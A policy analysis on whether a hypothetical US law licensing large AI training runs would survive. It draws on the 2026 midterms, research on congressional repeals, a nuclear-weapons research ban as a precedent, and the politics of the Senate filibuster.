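Some people who work in AI would support the limit out of conviction. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped to fund a group allied with the pro-safety side in the 2026 elections. These people have expertise and often money, but they are few and concentrated in a handful of cities, whereas there are Medicaid patients and hospitals in every congressional district.

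The drafters could try to copy Medicaid by sharing licence fees with the states. Governors would then have a reason to oppose repeal, but also a reason to want more licences issued. Sharing fees could also expose more of the statute to reconciliation.

A broader coalition might be more dependable. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that safety advocates will need the rest of the movement against AI in later fights, and should not give it up for a deal with the industry. That movement includes people worried about children, jobs and electricity bills, but not all of them care about large training runs, and some could be satisfied by other laws. Opposition to data centres is one of their strongest causes, but Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* argues that data centres are a difficult target because unions defend them and their effects are mostly local.

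### What voters think

Public opinion now favours slower development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

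Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. A limit on AI therefore has some chance of support from both parties, which the Affordable Care Act never had.

Still, people who think AI is moving too fast may not support a particular licence rule, and those who support the rule may not base their vote on it. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in November called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that the economy concerned voters most. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters went against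 data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. Opposition to a data centre is easier to organise than opposition to a training run, because neighbours can see the building.

### Campaign groups in the 2026 midterms

Most of the campaign spending on AI came from super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage puts their total at $72.3 million. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

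The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of its wins were in safe seats. By Gage's count, it backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent $4.8 million there on a Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

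The rival network, Public First, has received $40 million from Anthropic for its nonprofit arm. The Democrats it backed won their general-election races, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups campaigned against the industry's allies, and all of their targets lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

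A primary is a better test because both candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in New York against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending may have defeated a candidate without making policy friendlier to the industry.

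Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after these results, and thinks a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, if President Trump will sign it. That seems a fair reading of the immediate effect, but the advantage may not last until a fight over repeal. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the industry network had reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. But the network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, and its donors could easily give more if a licence requirement began to cost them money. The pro-safety side depends heavily on one AI company, whose interests could change once the statute applied to its own training runs.

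The elections also pushed the issue towards one party. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found that Democrats ran advertisements about holding the industry to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. The group had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. This may help Democrats pass a limit, but it could also give Republicans a reason to unite against one. Public First had tried to prevent that by backing Republicans who favoured safeguards. One of them, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won, but most of the others will not be in Congress to defend the statute.

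## How often Congress repeals its major laws

Senate procedure and organised support both make a statute harder to repeal, but it is difficult to estimate from either how long a statute will last. Political scientists have also counted the laws that later Congresses repealed. Their rates differ widely, mainly because they define repeal differently. Some count only famous reversals, while others count a law as repealed if it loses a single provision.

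### Major repeals since 1877

No government publication lists repeals. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built their own list from old newspapers, reference books and histories of each period, much as Mayhew had done for the passage of important laws. Their list contains 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They include the repeal of tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

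That is very few compared with the number of laws Congress passes. Howell, Adler and colleagues, in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, count 17,663 public laws over those fifty years. At the average rate, Congress would have made about 33 major repeals in the same period, or roughly one for every 500 new laws. Most of the new laws were minor, though, and Congress would have had little reason to repeal them.

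Even a major repeal may leave much of an act standing. The 1999 repeal of Glass-Steagall removed the parts of a 1933 banking act that kept ordinary banks out of investment banking, but federal deposit insurance, which the same act created, still exists.

To find out what leads Congress to repeal laws sooner, Ragusa and Birkhead used survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. Repeal became more likely as voters removed the members who had passed the law and as opinion in Congress moved left or right. It became less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

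Laws were most at risk of repeal when a united party returned to power after a long time in the minority. Ragusa and Birkhead measured that time by giving a party one point for each chamber it had failed to control in each of the previous five Congresses, for a maximum of ten. Republicans scored nine when they took over the House and Senate in 1995. For a majority with that score, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in unity raises the probability of repeal by 208%, so a 2% chance would become about 6%. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the whole decade.

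Control of Congress now changes hands so often that few new majorities will have as many grievances as the Republicans had in 1995. If the Republicans won back both chambers in 2028, they would score six, the same as in 2017. On this evidence, they would threaten an AI statute less than the 1995 majority threatened the laws it inherited, unless they were unusually united against it.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes a second test from the same research, in which he and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years as a repeal, an amendment, a reauthorisation, a spending bill or a new law. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa thinks this is partly because a pure repeal gives its sponsors little to bargain with. Sponsors of a new law can adjust it until enough members are satisfied, but a repeal only restores what came before. The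 finding probably understates the danger to a small provision, because Congress can repeal it in one section of a much larger bill.

The two researchers also found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If that is right, running the licensing office well would do little to protect the example statute from repeal. But it is hard to measure whether a law is defective independently of whether its opponents say it is.

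### Losing a single provision

An earlier study by Ragusa, described in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), used a much broader definition of repeal. Ragusa followed the landmark laws on Mayhew's list from 1951 to 2006 through a legal database and counted each one as repealed once Congress had formally repealed at least one of its provisions.

The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell steadily. According to Good Authority, a political science site that summarised the results, it peaked at about 13% per two-year Congress and was perhaps 3% after 40 years. Divided government, in which no single party holds the presidency and both chambers, reduced the risk by about a quarter. If the party that passed the law still controlled at least one chamber, the risk was about a fifth lower.

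A longer law has more provisions that Congress could repeal. Ragusa estimated that the Affordable Care Act had 1,300 provisions, and gave a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one of them if Republicans won only the House. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a rule that would have made businesses file a tax form for every supplier they paid more than $600. The forecast was correct, but few people would describe that change as a repeal of the Affordable Care Act.

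The two studies looked at different aspects of polarisation. The earlier one found that repeal was less likely when the parties were further apart, while the later one found that a united majority made repeal more likely. In recent decades the parties have moved further apart and become more united, so the two effects work against each other. It isn't clear which would be stronger in a future fight over AI.

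### Amendments and the end of programmes

Neither study counts amendments that change a law without repealing any of it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied those in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so they were measuring how long the original bargain lasted. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, united ones. In a later project, described in the research grant database Grantome, they found that Congress amended a law sooner if it had passed it under divided government.

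Ragusa found nearly the opposite for repeal. Laws passed under divided government were more durable, though only when he followed them for long enough. Both results could be right, because a compromise may contain gaps and awkward provisions that Congress soon has to fix, yet still leave each party with something it wants to keep. An AI statute with support from both parties might survive for a long time while Congress repeatedly changed its computation threshold.

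How long people expect a law to last also affects how well it works. Maltzman and Shipan point out in their project description that people who expect Congress to rescind or revise a law have little reason to invest in complying with it. An AI developer that expected the licence requirement to last three years might put off hiring the staff it needed to apply and spend the money on lobbying instead.

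*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, studied programmes rather than statutes, tracking when Congress ended or changed the budgets of federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme when its party make-up had moved away from that of the Congress that created the programme. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the licensing office's situation. If Congress stopped funding the office but left the example statute alone, the statute would still count as alive in both of Ragusa's datasets.

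### From a rate to a chance of survival

A hazard rate is the chance that a law in force at the start of a period will be gone by the end of it. If the rate is *h* every year, a share 1 − *h* of laws survives the first year. The same share of those survives the second year, and so on, so the share left after *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If, for illustration, Congress repealed 2% of its surviving major laws each year, 85% would remain after two presidential terms (0.98^8 ≈ 0.85). At 5% a year, 66% would remain.

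In Ragusa's 2010 study, the repeal rate changes with the age of the law, so calculating a law's chance of survival requires a different rate for each Congress. The published summaries give only the peak rate and the rate after 40 years. If the risk rises in equal steps from 2.6% in the first Congress to 13% in the fifth, the chance that a law gets through four Congresses without losing a provision is 0.974 × 0.948 × 0.922 × 0.896, or 76%.

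Calculating a major law's risk of repeal requires the number of major laws in force, which is missing. Mayhew counted 267 important laws between 1947 and 1990. If about 300 major laws were in force at any time, which is only a guess, 1.3 repeals per Congress would give each law about a 0.4% chance of being repealed in a given Congress.

| Assumed risk | Surviving after 8 years | Surviving after 20 years |
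|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 85% | 67% |
| 5% a year | 66% | 36% |
| Loss of any provision: rises to 13% per Congress at year 10, then falls evenly to 3% at year 40 | 76% | 37% |
| Major repeal: 0.4% per Congress | 98% | 96% |

The example statute would fall somewhere between the last two rows, which are far apart. It would have far fewer provisions than the Affordable Care Act, so Congress would be less likely to repeal one of them just to tidy up the law. But a short act depends more on each provision. If Congress repealed only the sentence requiring a licence, the rest would be useless.

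### A forecast for the Congress of 2025 and 2026

Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers before the 119th Congress began in January 2025, and they had promised to undo several Democratic laws. Ragusa expected the repeals to be minor compared with those promises. The party was probably more united than in 2017, but it had not been out of power for long, and in his research unified control of government only weakly predicted repeal.

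He thought Congress was more likely to make modest changes to the Affordable Care Act than to repeal it. He also thought two 2022 laws had a good chance of surviving: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. Intel alone stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion under the CHIPS Act. Eighteen House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits "prematurely."

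The CHIPS Act survived, and the budget law that Republicans passed in July 2025 raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The same law cut Medicaid but did not repeal the Affordable Care Act, so Ragusa was broadly right about that too, although "modest" understates the Medicaid cuts.

Ragusa's forecast for the Inflation Reduction Act was less accurate. Congress ended the act's $7,500 credit for buyers of electric cars, cut short the credits for wind and solar power, and repealed the section that had set up a $27 billion fund for reducing greenhouse gases. Other parts of the act remained, including Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices. By the standard of Ragusa's 2010 study, Congress had repealed the act within three years, though not in the everyday sense of the word. Ragusa had warned that the forecast covered only formal repeal and that Congress could get much the same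 result by amending the law or withholding money.

Ragusa also wrote that if the core of the two laws survived, the probability of repeal would drop dramatically starting in 2027. The 2010 study does not support that prediction, because its findings imply that the risk to a law passed in 2022 would keep growing until about 2032. Supporters of an AI statute would therefore be unwise to assume it was safe after its first four years.

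### The ban on research towards small nuclear weapons

A closer comparison for a limit on AI is a law that appears too obscure for any list of landmark laws. In November 1993 Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, a third the force of the Hiroshima bomb. After the Gulf War of 1991, the air force had reportedly asked for a study of small warheads that could destroy underground bunkers. The House Armed Services Committee feared that such weapons would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war and undercut efforts to stop other countries from building their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* traces the ban's later history.

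Congress began to loosen the ban well before repealing it. In 2000 it allowed limited research for a study of buried targets. Two years later the House voted 362 to 53 to permit research but not development, but the final bill left out the change. In 2003 the Bush administration asked for full repeal, arguing that the ban had a "chilling effect" on scientists because it covered any work that might lead to a small weapon. Opponents of the ban added that no other country had such a ban.

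The Senate voted 51 to 43 to reject an attempt to keep the ban. A separate repeal bill would have needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, nine more than that, but the repeal was part of the annual defence bill, whose final version passed the Senate 95 to 3. President Bush signed it six days before the ban's tenth anniversary. The ban was almost exactly the age at which Ragusa found laws most at risk, though one case can't confirm the pattern.

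Congress did not remove every restriction. Senator Jack Reed wanted to continue the ban on engineering development, the stage at which designers turn a concept into something a factory can produce. Senator John Warner proposed to allow that work if Congress specifically authorised it, and won by 59 to 38. The two agreed in debate that the administration would have to get a prohibition lifted under Reed's version and get an authorisation under Warner's. Either would take an act of Congress, but officials at the nuclear weapons agency expected that money for a weapon in the ordinary defence and spending bills would count as authorisation.

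The repeal also had less immediate effect than its opponents feared. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research* reports that in the same month Congress halved the requested funding for a study of a bunker-penetrating bomb. Congress also withheld $4 million of the $6 million for new weapon concepts until it received a report on the nuclear stockpile. The head of the weapons agency said there was no list of small weapons the agency was "thirsting to develop."

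The next serious test came in 2018, when the Trump administration wanted a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. By then, the energy secretary had to request specific authorisation and funding for any new or modified warhead, whatever its yield (Congressional Research Service, *New Nuclear Warheads*, 2018). The House and Senate bills would both have repealed the remaining restriction on low-yield weapons and provided $65 million for the new warhead (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Differences Between House and Senate FY 2019 NDAA on Major Nuclear Provisions*, 2018). The compromise bill approved the warhead but essentially kept the general rule (Leone, *House Approves Final 2019 NDAA; Senate Could Vote Next Week*, 2018). Construction depended on a specific request for funding, according to the American Institute of Physics.

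So a rule requiring permission outlasted an outright ban, but Congress gave permission within months of being asked. The example statute already requires permission, though from an office rather than Congress, and its licences might be just as easy to get under a President who wanted them granted.

The comparison probably understates the pressure to lift an AI limit. The weapons ban applied to government laboratories, and no company was losing sales because of it, whereas AI developers might lose sales under a limit on training. But few voters had heard of the weapons ban, and an attempt to lift a limit on AI would be front-page news.

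### Why the average may mislead

Ragusa interprets the fall in repeal risk after ten years as a sign that old laws become entrenched. Some surely do, but the average risk among surviving laws would fall even if no law became safer, because the most vulnerable laws are repealed first.

If Congress passed 1,000 laws, half with a 1% risk of repeal every year and half with a 9% risk, the average risk in the first year would be 5%. After 20 years, about 409 of the safer laws and 76 of the riskier ones would be left, and the average risk would have dropped to 2.3%. An AI statute that had lasted ten years might therefore be one of the safer laws, or a riskier one that had been lucky so far.

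The survival formula also treats the risk as the same every year. For a limit on a strategic technology, the risk would probably come in bursts. Mayhew and Yan use Ragusa and Birkhead's count of *New York Times* articles mentioning both "Congress" and "repeal," which has five tall peaks since 1900. Four concern Prohibition, labour law or health insurance. The fifth is from 1939, when the outbreak of war in Europe led to a fight over the Neutrality Act's ban on arms sales to countries at war. Congress lifted the ban about two months after the war began.

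Something similar could happen to a limit on AI if China seemed about to overtake the United States. Suppose the risk of repeal is 2% in an ordinary year and 40% in a year like that. One such year in eight would cut the statute's chance of surviving all eight from 85% to 52%. A long-run average wouldn't show this danger, because most years are ordinary.

How long the limit lasts could also depend on the circumstances in which Congress passes it. If Congress acted in a panic after an AI disaster, the statute might resemble the wartime laws that Congress repealed once the danger had passed. A limit that came out of several years of ordinary politics would resemble those laws less, but it would also have less of a shock to help it through the Senate.

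Even fierce opposition does not always lead to repeal. Mayhew and Yan identify three great repeal drives, against Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted labour unions. The Taft-Hartley Act is still law, although Democrats called for repeal of all or part of it in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980 and controlled both chambers of Congress for most of that time.

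## Whether the Senate's 60-vote threshold will last

The filibuster is one reason the Taft-Hartley Act is still law. In 1965 the House voted to repeal its most disputed section, which lets states ban contracts requiring workers to join a union. Opponents of repeal filibustered the bill in the Senate, and its sponsors gave up the next year. A limit on AI could have the same protection only while the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold for cloture, which 51 senators can abolish at any time.

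### The dispute over entrenched rules

The threshold looks very secure on paper. Under Senate Rule V, the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them as they provide. Rule XXII, the cloture rule, requires three-fifths of all senators to end debate on a bill, but two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. If every senator votes, ending debate on a proposal to abolish the 60-vote threshold therefore takes 67 votes. The Senate added the continuity provision to Rule V in 1959, and nobody who voted on it is still in office.

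The two-thirds vote needed to end debate on a change to Senate rules looks a lot like the formal entrenchment that courts refuse to recognise in statutes. The law professors Catherine Fisk and Erwin Chemerinsky argued in a 1997 article, *The Filibuster*, that this requirement is unconstitutional for the same reason. In their view, one Senate cannot take away a later Senate's power to set its own rules by majority vote. They did not object to filibusters as such, so under their argument a newly elected Senate could keep or drop the 60-vote threshold with 51 votes.

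Vice President Richard Nixon had taken much the same position while presiding over the Senate in 1957. The Senate itself agreed in 1975, by 51 votes to 42, during a fight over cloture, which then required a two-thirds vote. It soon withdrew that precedent as part of the compromise that lowered the threshold to 60 votes.

Defenders of the rules rely on the clause of the Constitution that lets each chamber determine its own proceedings. They add that there is never really a new Senate, because most senators carry over. The Supreme Court called the Senate "a continuing body" in 1927, in a case about an investigation that continued into a new Congress. That continuity explains why the Senate doesn't have to readopt its rules every two years, but not why 51 senators should be unable to change them.

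*Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)*, a 2013 post on the legal blog Point of Order, makes a better case for the defence. It points out that no court has applied the anti-entrenchment rule to a chamber's internal rules, and that nearly all such rules sometimes stop a majority from doing what it wants. For example, a state legislature can't forbid its successors to move the capital, but either house could require any bill moving it to pass through several committees in a fixed order. If a simple majority had a constitutional right to act at once, those committee rules would be invalid too. The lawyers Virginia Seitz and Joseph Guerra argued in 2004 that committee chairs and the majority leader also block things that most senators want, and that nobody thinks their powers unconstitutional.

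The post is less convincing when it argues against the middle position, that a supermajority rule is valid as long as a simple majority can change it. It calls this position incoherent because a protective rule that a majority can repeal would protect nothing. But 51 senators have been able to abolish the 60-vote threshold since at least 2013, and it has kept blocking bills because fewer than 51 have wanted to abolish it.

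Scholars also disagree about when a Senate majority may change the rules. Fisk and Chemerinsky's argument gives that power to a new Senate at the start of a Congress. McGinnis and Rappaport think this misreads Blackstone, whose point was that a legislature has the same power at any later time as it had before. On their reading, the Senate cannot bind itself even from one day to the next, so a majority may change the rules at any time.

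The courts have declined to settle any of this. In 2012 Common Cause, a government reform group, challenged the 60-vote threshold in court with four House members and three young people who had come to the country illegally as children. The House had passed a bill offering people like them a route to legal residence, but only 55 senators had voted to end debate on it, five short of the 60 needed. In *Common Cause v. Biden*, Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and because there were "no judicially manageable standards" for reviewing how the Senate limits its own debates.

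An appeals court agreed in 2014 on the narrower ground that the plaintiffs had sued the Vice President and some Senate officers, when the Senate itself had caused their injury. The Constitution protects senators from lawsuits over their legislative acts, so it is hard to see whom anyone could sue instead. Judges are therefore unlikely either to strike down the threshold or to stop a majority from ending it.

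### How a simple majority changes a rule

A majority can get around the two-thirds requirement by using the nuclear option, which changes how the Senate applies a rule without changing the rule's text. A senator who thinks the Senate is misapplying a rule raises a point of order. The presiding officer rules on it, usually on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's non-partisan expert on procedure. Any senator can appeal the ruling to the full Senate, which decides by simple majority. The result is a precedent that governs later cases, even if it contradicts the text of the rule.

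But opponents can normally filibuster the appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains how John Thune, the Republican majority leader, avoided this in September 2025. Thune wanted the Senate to confirm 48 of President Trump's nominees together, and a resolution allowing it needed 60 votes for cloture. The cloture vote failed on 11 September, 52 to 47. Thune voted no because only a senator on the winning side can ask the Senate to vote again. He then asked, and the Senate agreed, 52 to 45.

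Senators may not debate a cloture vote or a motion to reconsider one, so an appeal made between the two goes to a vote immediately. Thune raised a point of order at that stage, arguing that cloture on this kind of resolution needed only a simple majority. The presiding officer correctly ruled against him under the existing precedents, and Thune appealed. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to overturn the ruling. It then repeated the cloture vote and invoked cloture 53 to 43, since a simple majority was now sufficient.

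The manoeuvre took one day and no two-thirds vote, and Rule XXII still contains the words "three-fifths." Suppose 55 senators wanted to repeal the example statute and cloture on their bill had just failed. Their leader could follow the same steps with a point of order about bills, and could succeed without four of the 55. But some senators who favour repeal may not want to end the filibuster, and their reluctance is now the threshold's only real defence.

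### What the Senate has changed since 2013

The Senate has repeatedly lowered its own procedural barriers by simple-majority vote. In the table, the first number in each vote is the total for the side that wanted the change.

| Date | Change | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Cloture by simple majority for all nominations except to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| April 2017 | The same for the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
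| April 2019 | Debate after cloture cut from 30 hours to two for district judges and most executive posts | 51–48, twice |
| May 2025 | No cloture needed for resolutions cancelling California's vehicle waivers | Party-line votes |
| June–July 2025 | A budget bill measured against a baseline that hid most of its cost | 53–47 |
| September 2025 | Cloture by simple majority for groups of nominees | 53–45 and 52–47 |

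Democrats made the first change when Republicans were blocking three of President Obama's nominees to an important appeals court. Three of the 55 Democrats voted against it. Republicans extended the change four years later to confirm Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, still described the legislative filibuster as "central to the nature of the Senate," according to The Fulcrum.

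In April 2017, 61 senators from both parties seemed to agree with McConnell when they signed a letter asking their leaders to preserve the filibuster for bills. Less than five years later, 48 Democrats voted for an exception that would have let a voting rights bill pass by simple majority once its opponents had finished speaking. The exception failed because the other two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans. Many of the 48 had signed the letter, so a senator's stated support for the filibuster is weak evidence of how that senator will vote in a later Congress.

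The Senate's votes in May 2025 came closest to ending the filibuster on ordinary legislation. The Environmental Protection Agency had granted California waivers to set vehicle standards stricter than the federal ones. Republicans wanted to cancel the waivers under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn agency rules without a filibuster. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the act's fast procedure did not apply.

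Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, described what happened next in a memo to colleagues, *Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA* (Padilla, 2025). He explains that the majority first had to deal with the act's provision that senators waive "all points of order" against such a resolution. Thune argued that this provision conflicted with two other subsections, which mention appeals. The presiding officer put the question to the Senate instead of ruling on it, and the majority voted to allow points of order. Thune then used a point of order to establish that California's waivers qualified under the act after all. The next day the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver for the state's plan to phase out new petrol cars.

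Padilla, who was not neutral, thought the Senate had "effectively repealed" part of a statute without the House or the President. That goes a little too far, because the 1996 act expressly recognises each chamber's right to change the procedures it contains. But the practical lesson applies to the example statute. Its drafters might add a clause that forbids the Senate to consider a repeal without 60 votes, much as Congress tried to shield the Medicare board's cuts, but a simple majority could quickly set that clause aside, whether or not it changed the general rule.

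Padilla also predicted that Republicans might soon do something similar with the budget. They wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent through reconciliation, whose rules bar a bill from increasing deficits beyond the years it covers. The cuts were about to expire, so under the usual accounting method, extending them would cost trillions of dollars. Republicans instead treated the cuts as already permanent, which made an extension look almost free. Democrats challenged this, and the Senate rejected the challenge by 53 to 47. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republicans did not accept that they had changed any rule, because they maintained that the budget laws let the committee chair choose the baseline for measuring a bill's cost.

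The change that lets the Senate confirm nominees in groups has had the most visible effect on how it spends its time. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) estimates that confirming 48 people one at a time would have taken 168 hours of floor time, while a group takes about 62.5 hours regardless of its size. The second group had 108 people. The director of an AI licensing office would probably be eligible, since the new procedure excludes only judges and 21 of the highest executive posts. A President who disliked the example statute could get a nominee for its most important job confirmed in the same vote as dozens of ambassadors and prosecutors.

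Neither party has restored a barrier that the other removed. But most of these changes concern nominations, where a filibuster leaves a post empty and the majority feels the loss immediately. The filibuster for ordinary bills has survived three periods since 2013 in which one party held the presidency and both chambers: 2017–18, 2021–22, and the Congress that ends in January 2027.

### The standoff over the SAVE America Act

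The most recent hard test of the threshold was the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to vote. The House had passed it and President Trump made it a priority, but Senate Democrats would not provide the votes for cloture. Trump demanded that Republicans end the filibuster, as he had during a government shutdown in 2025, when he urged them to play what he called their "TRUMP CARD," Newsweek reported.

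In late July 2026 Trump said the Senate should not leave for its August break before passing the bill or ending the filibuster. Thune replied that Republicans would not end it. Elliott (2026), in *John Thune Isn't Bowing to Trump's Pressure*, reports that the White House had called in nearly two dozen Republican senators to press them. According to a senior Republican aide, 15 of the 20 who went firmly refused. With 53 seats and the Vice President's vote, Republicans could have ended the filibuster only if no more than three of their senators opposed it.

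Senator John Curtis of Utah wrote in a newspaper article that he would not support "any effort to end or alter the filibuster" (Raw Story, *Another Republican senator defies Trump on the SAVE America Act*, 2026). The Senate held an overnight session in August but ended it without passing the SAVE America Act (Scripps News, *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act*, 2026). Republican leaders were still refusing to change the rule when their party lost the Senate in November.

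R Street Institute's *Save the SAVE America Act by Enforcing the Senate’s Rules* describes a split between conservatives who would abolish the filibuster and those, like Senator Mike Lee, who would make opponents hold the floor and keep talking. Lee calls the current version, which doesn't require speeches, the "zombie filibuster."

A popular figure in the party, who could end careers in primaries, spent months publicly asking for a change to the 60-vote threshold, without success. This is the best evidence that the threshold can withstand pressure. Senators were better placed than House members to resist because they serve six-year terms and choose their leader by secret ballot.

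Republicans had reasons to keep the filibuster besides devotion to the rule. By July they could see that they might soon be in the minority, where it would be their main weapon. Fahlberg (2026), in *Breaking the Filibuster*, found that most of them feared a political backlash and damage to the Senate if they abolished it first. That reason disappears once the other party has done so. Fahlberg also describes the White House's early efforts as limited, well short of a full lobbying campaign. And Republicans stood to gain only one voting bill. They had already passed their tax cuts through reconciliation and confirmed their nominees by simple majority, so the filibuster was obstructing them less than it will obstruct a party that wants to pass regulatory laws.

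### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will soon be that party. They will have 56 seats, five more than the 51 they need for the nuclear option, since Vice President Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists at least four members of the caucus who have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. If all four voted no, the caucus could lose only one more vote.

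They may well lose more. Several of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas. Andy Kim of New Jersey has called a rule change "a double-edged sword" and wants to try other methods first, while Ed Markey of Massachusetts is more open to a change. The political scientist Gregory Wawro told Greene that a larger majority will not necessarily vote "in lockstep."

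The contest for Democratic Senate leader hinted at the caucus's view of the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who called the filibuster anti-democratic, challenged Chuck Schumer, who has refused to take a position on it since the election. Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December, and promised only that the caucus would discuss the matter "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). The result doesn't show that 38 senators want to keep the rule, since leadership elections depend on many other things and Schumer led the 2022 attempt to change it. Van Hollen had also said that the final decision wasn't up to him (News From The States, 2026, *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster*).

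The question is less urgent because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If Democrats ended the filibuster in 2027, he could still veto any bill they passed without Republican help, so they would suffer politically for ending it and get no laws in return. Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, therefore thinks the dispute is unlikely to reach a decisive point before the 2028 election.

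Likewise, if Trump were willing to sign the example statute, some Republican senators would probably vote for it too, so its sponsors might reach 60 votes and not need the nuclear option.

Tomasky (2026) argues in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* that Democrats should not wait, and that a Democratic Senate under a Republican President is exactly the right time for reform. The political scientist Steven Taylor makes a related argument in Outside the Beltway's *The 2028 Senate Map and the Filibuster* (2026). Republicans would have to gain seven seats in 2028 to be sure of controlling the Senate, which he considers exceedingly unlikely, so Democrats can expect to hold it until at least the 2030 elections. A party that expects to be in the majority for four years has less reason to protect the minority's powers than the Republicans had last summer.

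### Partial reforms

The Senate could also weaken the filibuster without abolishing it, and proposals to do that seem to have wider support than abolition. Rosen, Warner and King oppose abolition, but all three voted for the exception in 2022, so they might support a narrower change.

One idea is a talking filibuster, which would require opponents of a bill to hold the floor. Van Hollen complained to colleagues that the present rule lets senators block legislation "while sitting at home." Under a talking filibuster, 41 senators could still delay a repeal of the example statute, but only by continuing to speak, perhaps for weeks, and a patient majority might outlast them. How much protection the statute kept would depend on details such as how often each senator could speak.

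Another possibility is an exception for particular subjects, like the one Democrats wanted for voting rights. An exception for AI laws would make the example statute easier to pass but also easier to repeal, since it would be hard to write one that covered only stricter laws. A July 2026 column in Jewish World Review mentions a third, suspending the filibuster for a few months at the start of each Congress. That would give a new majority its best chance to repeal a limit just after winning an election.

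The most detailed plan comes from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January. They published it in October 2026, before anyone knew which party would win the Senate. According to Krakoff's *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026), a statement from Merkley's office, the plan would keep the cloture vote before a bill's final passage but drop those on taking up a bill, on amendments and on nominations. Bipartisan bills that had cleared a committee could pass quickly by a two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority under a separate procedure. Bipartisan spending bills could pass in two days. Mesa adds that debate after cloture would fall from 30 hours to 12.

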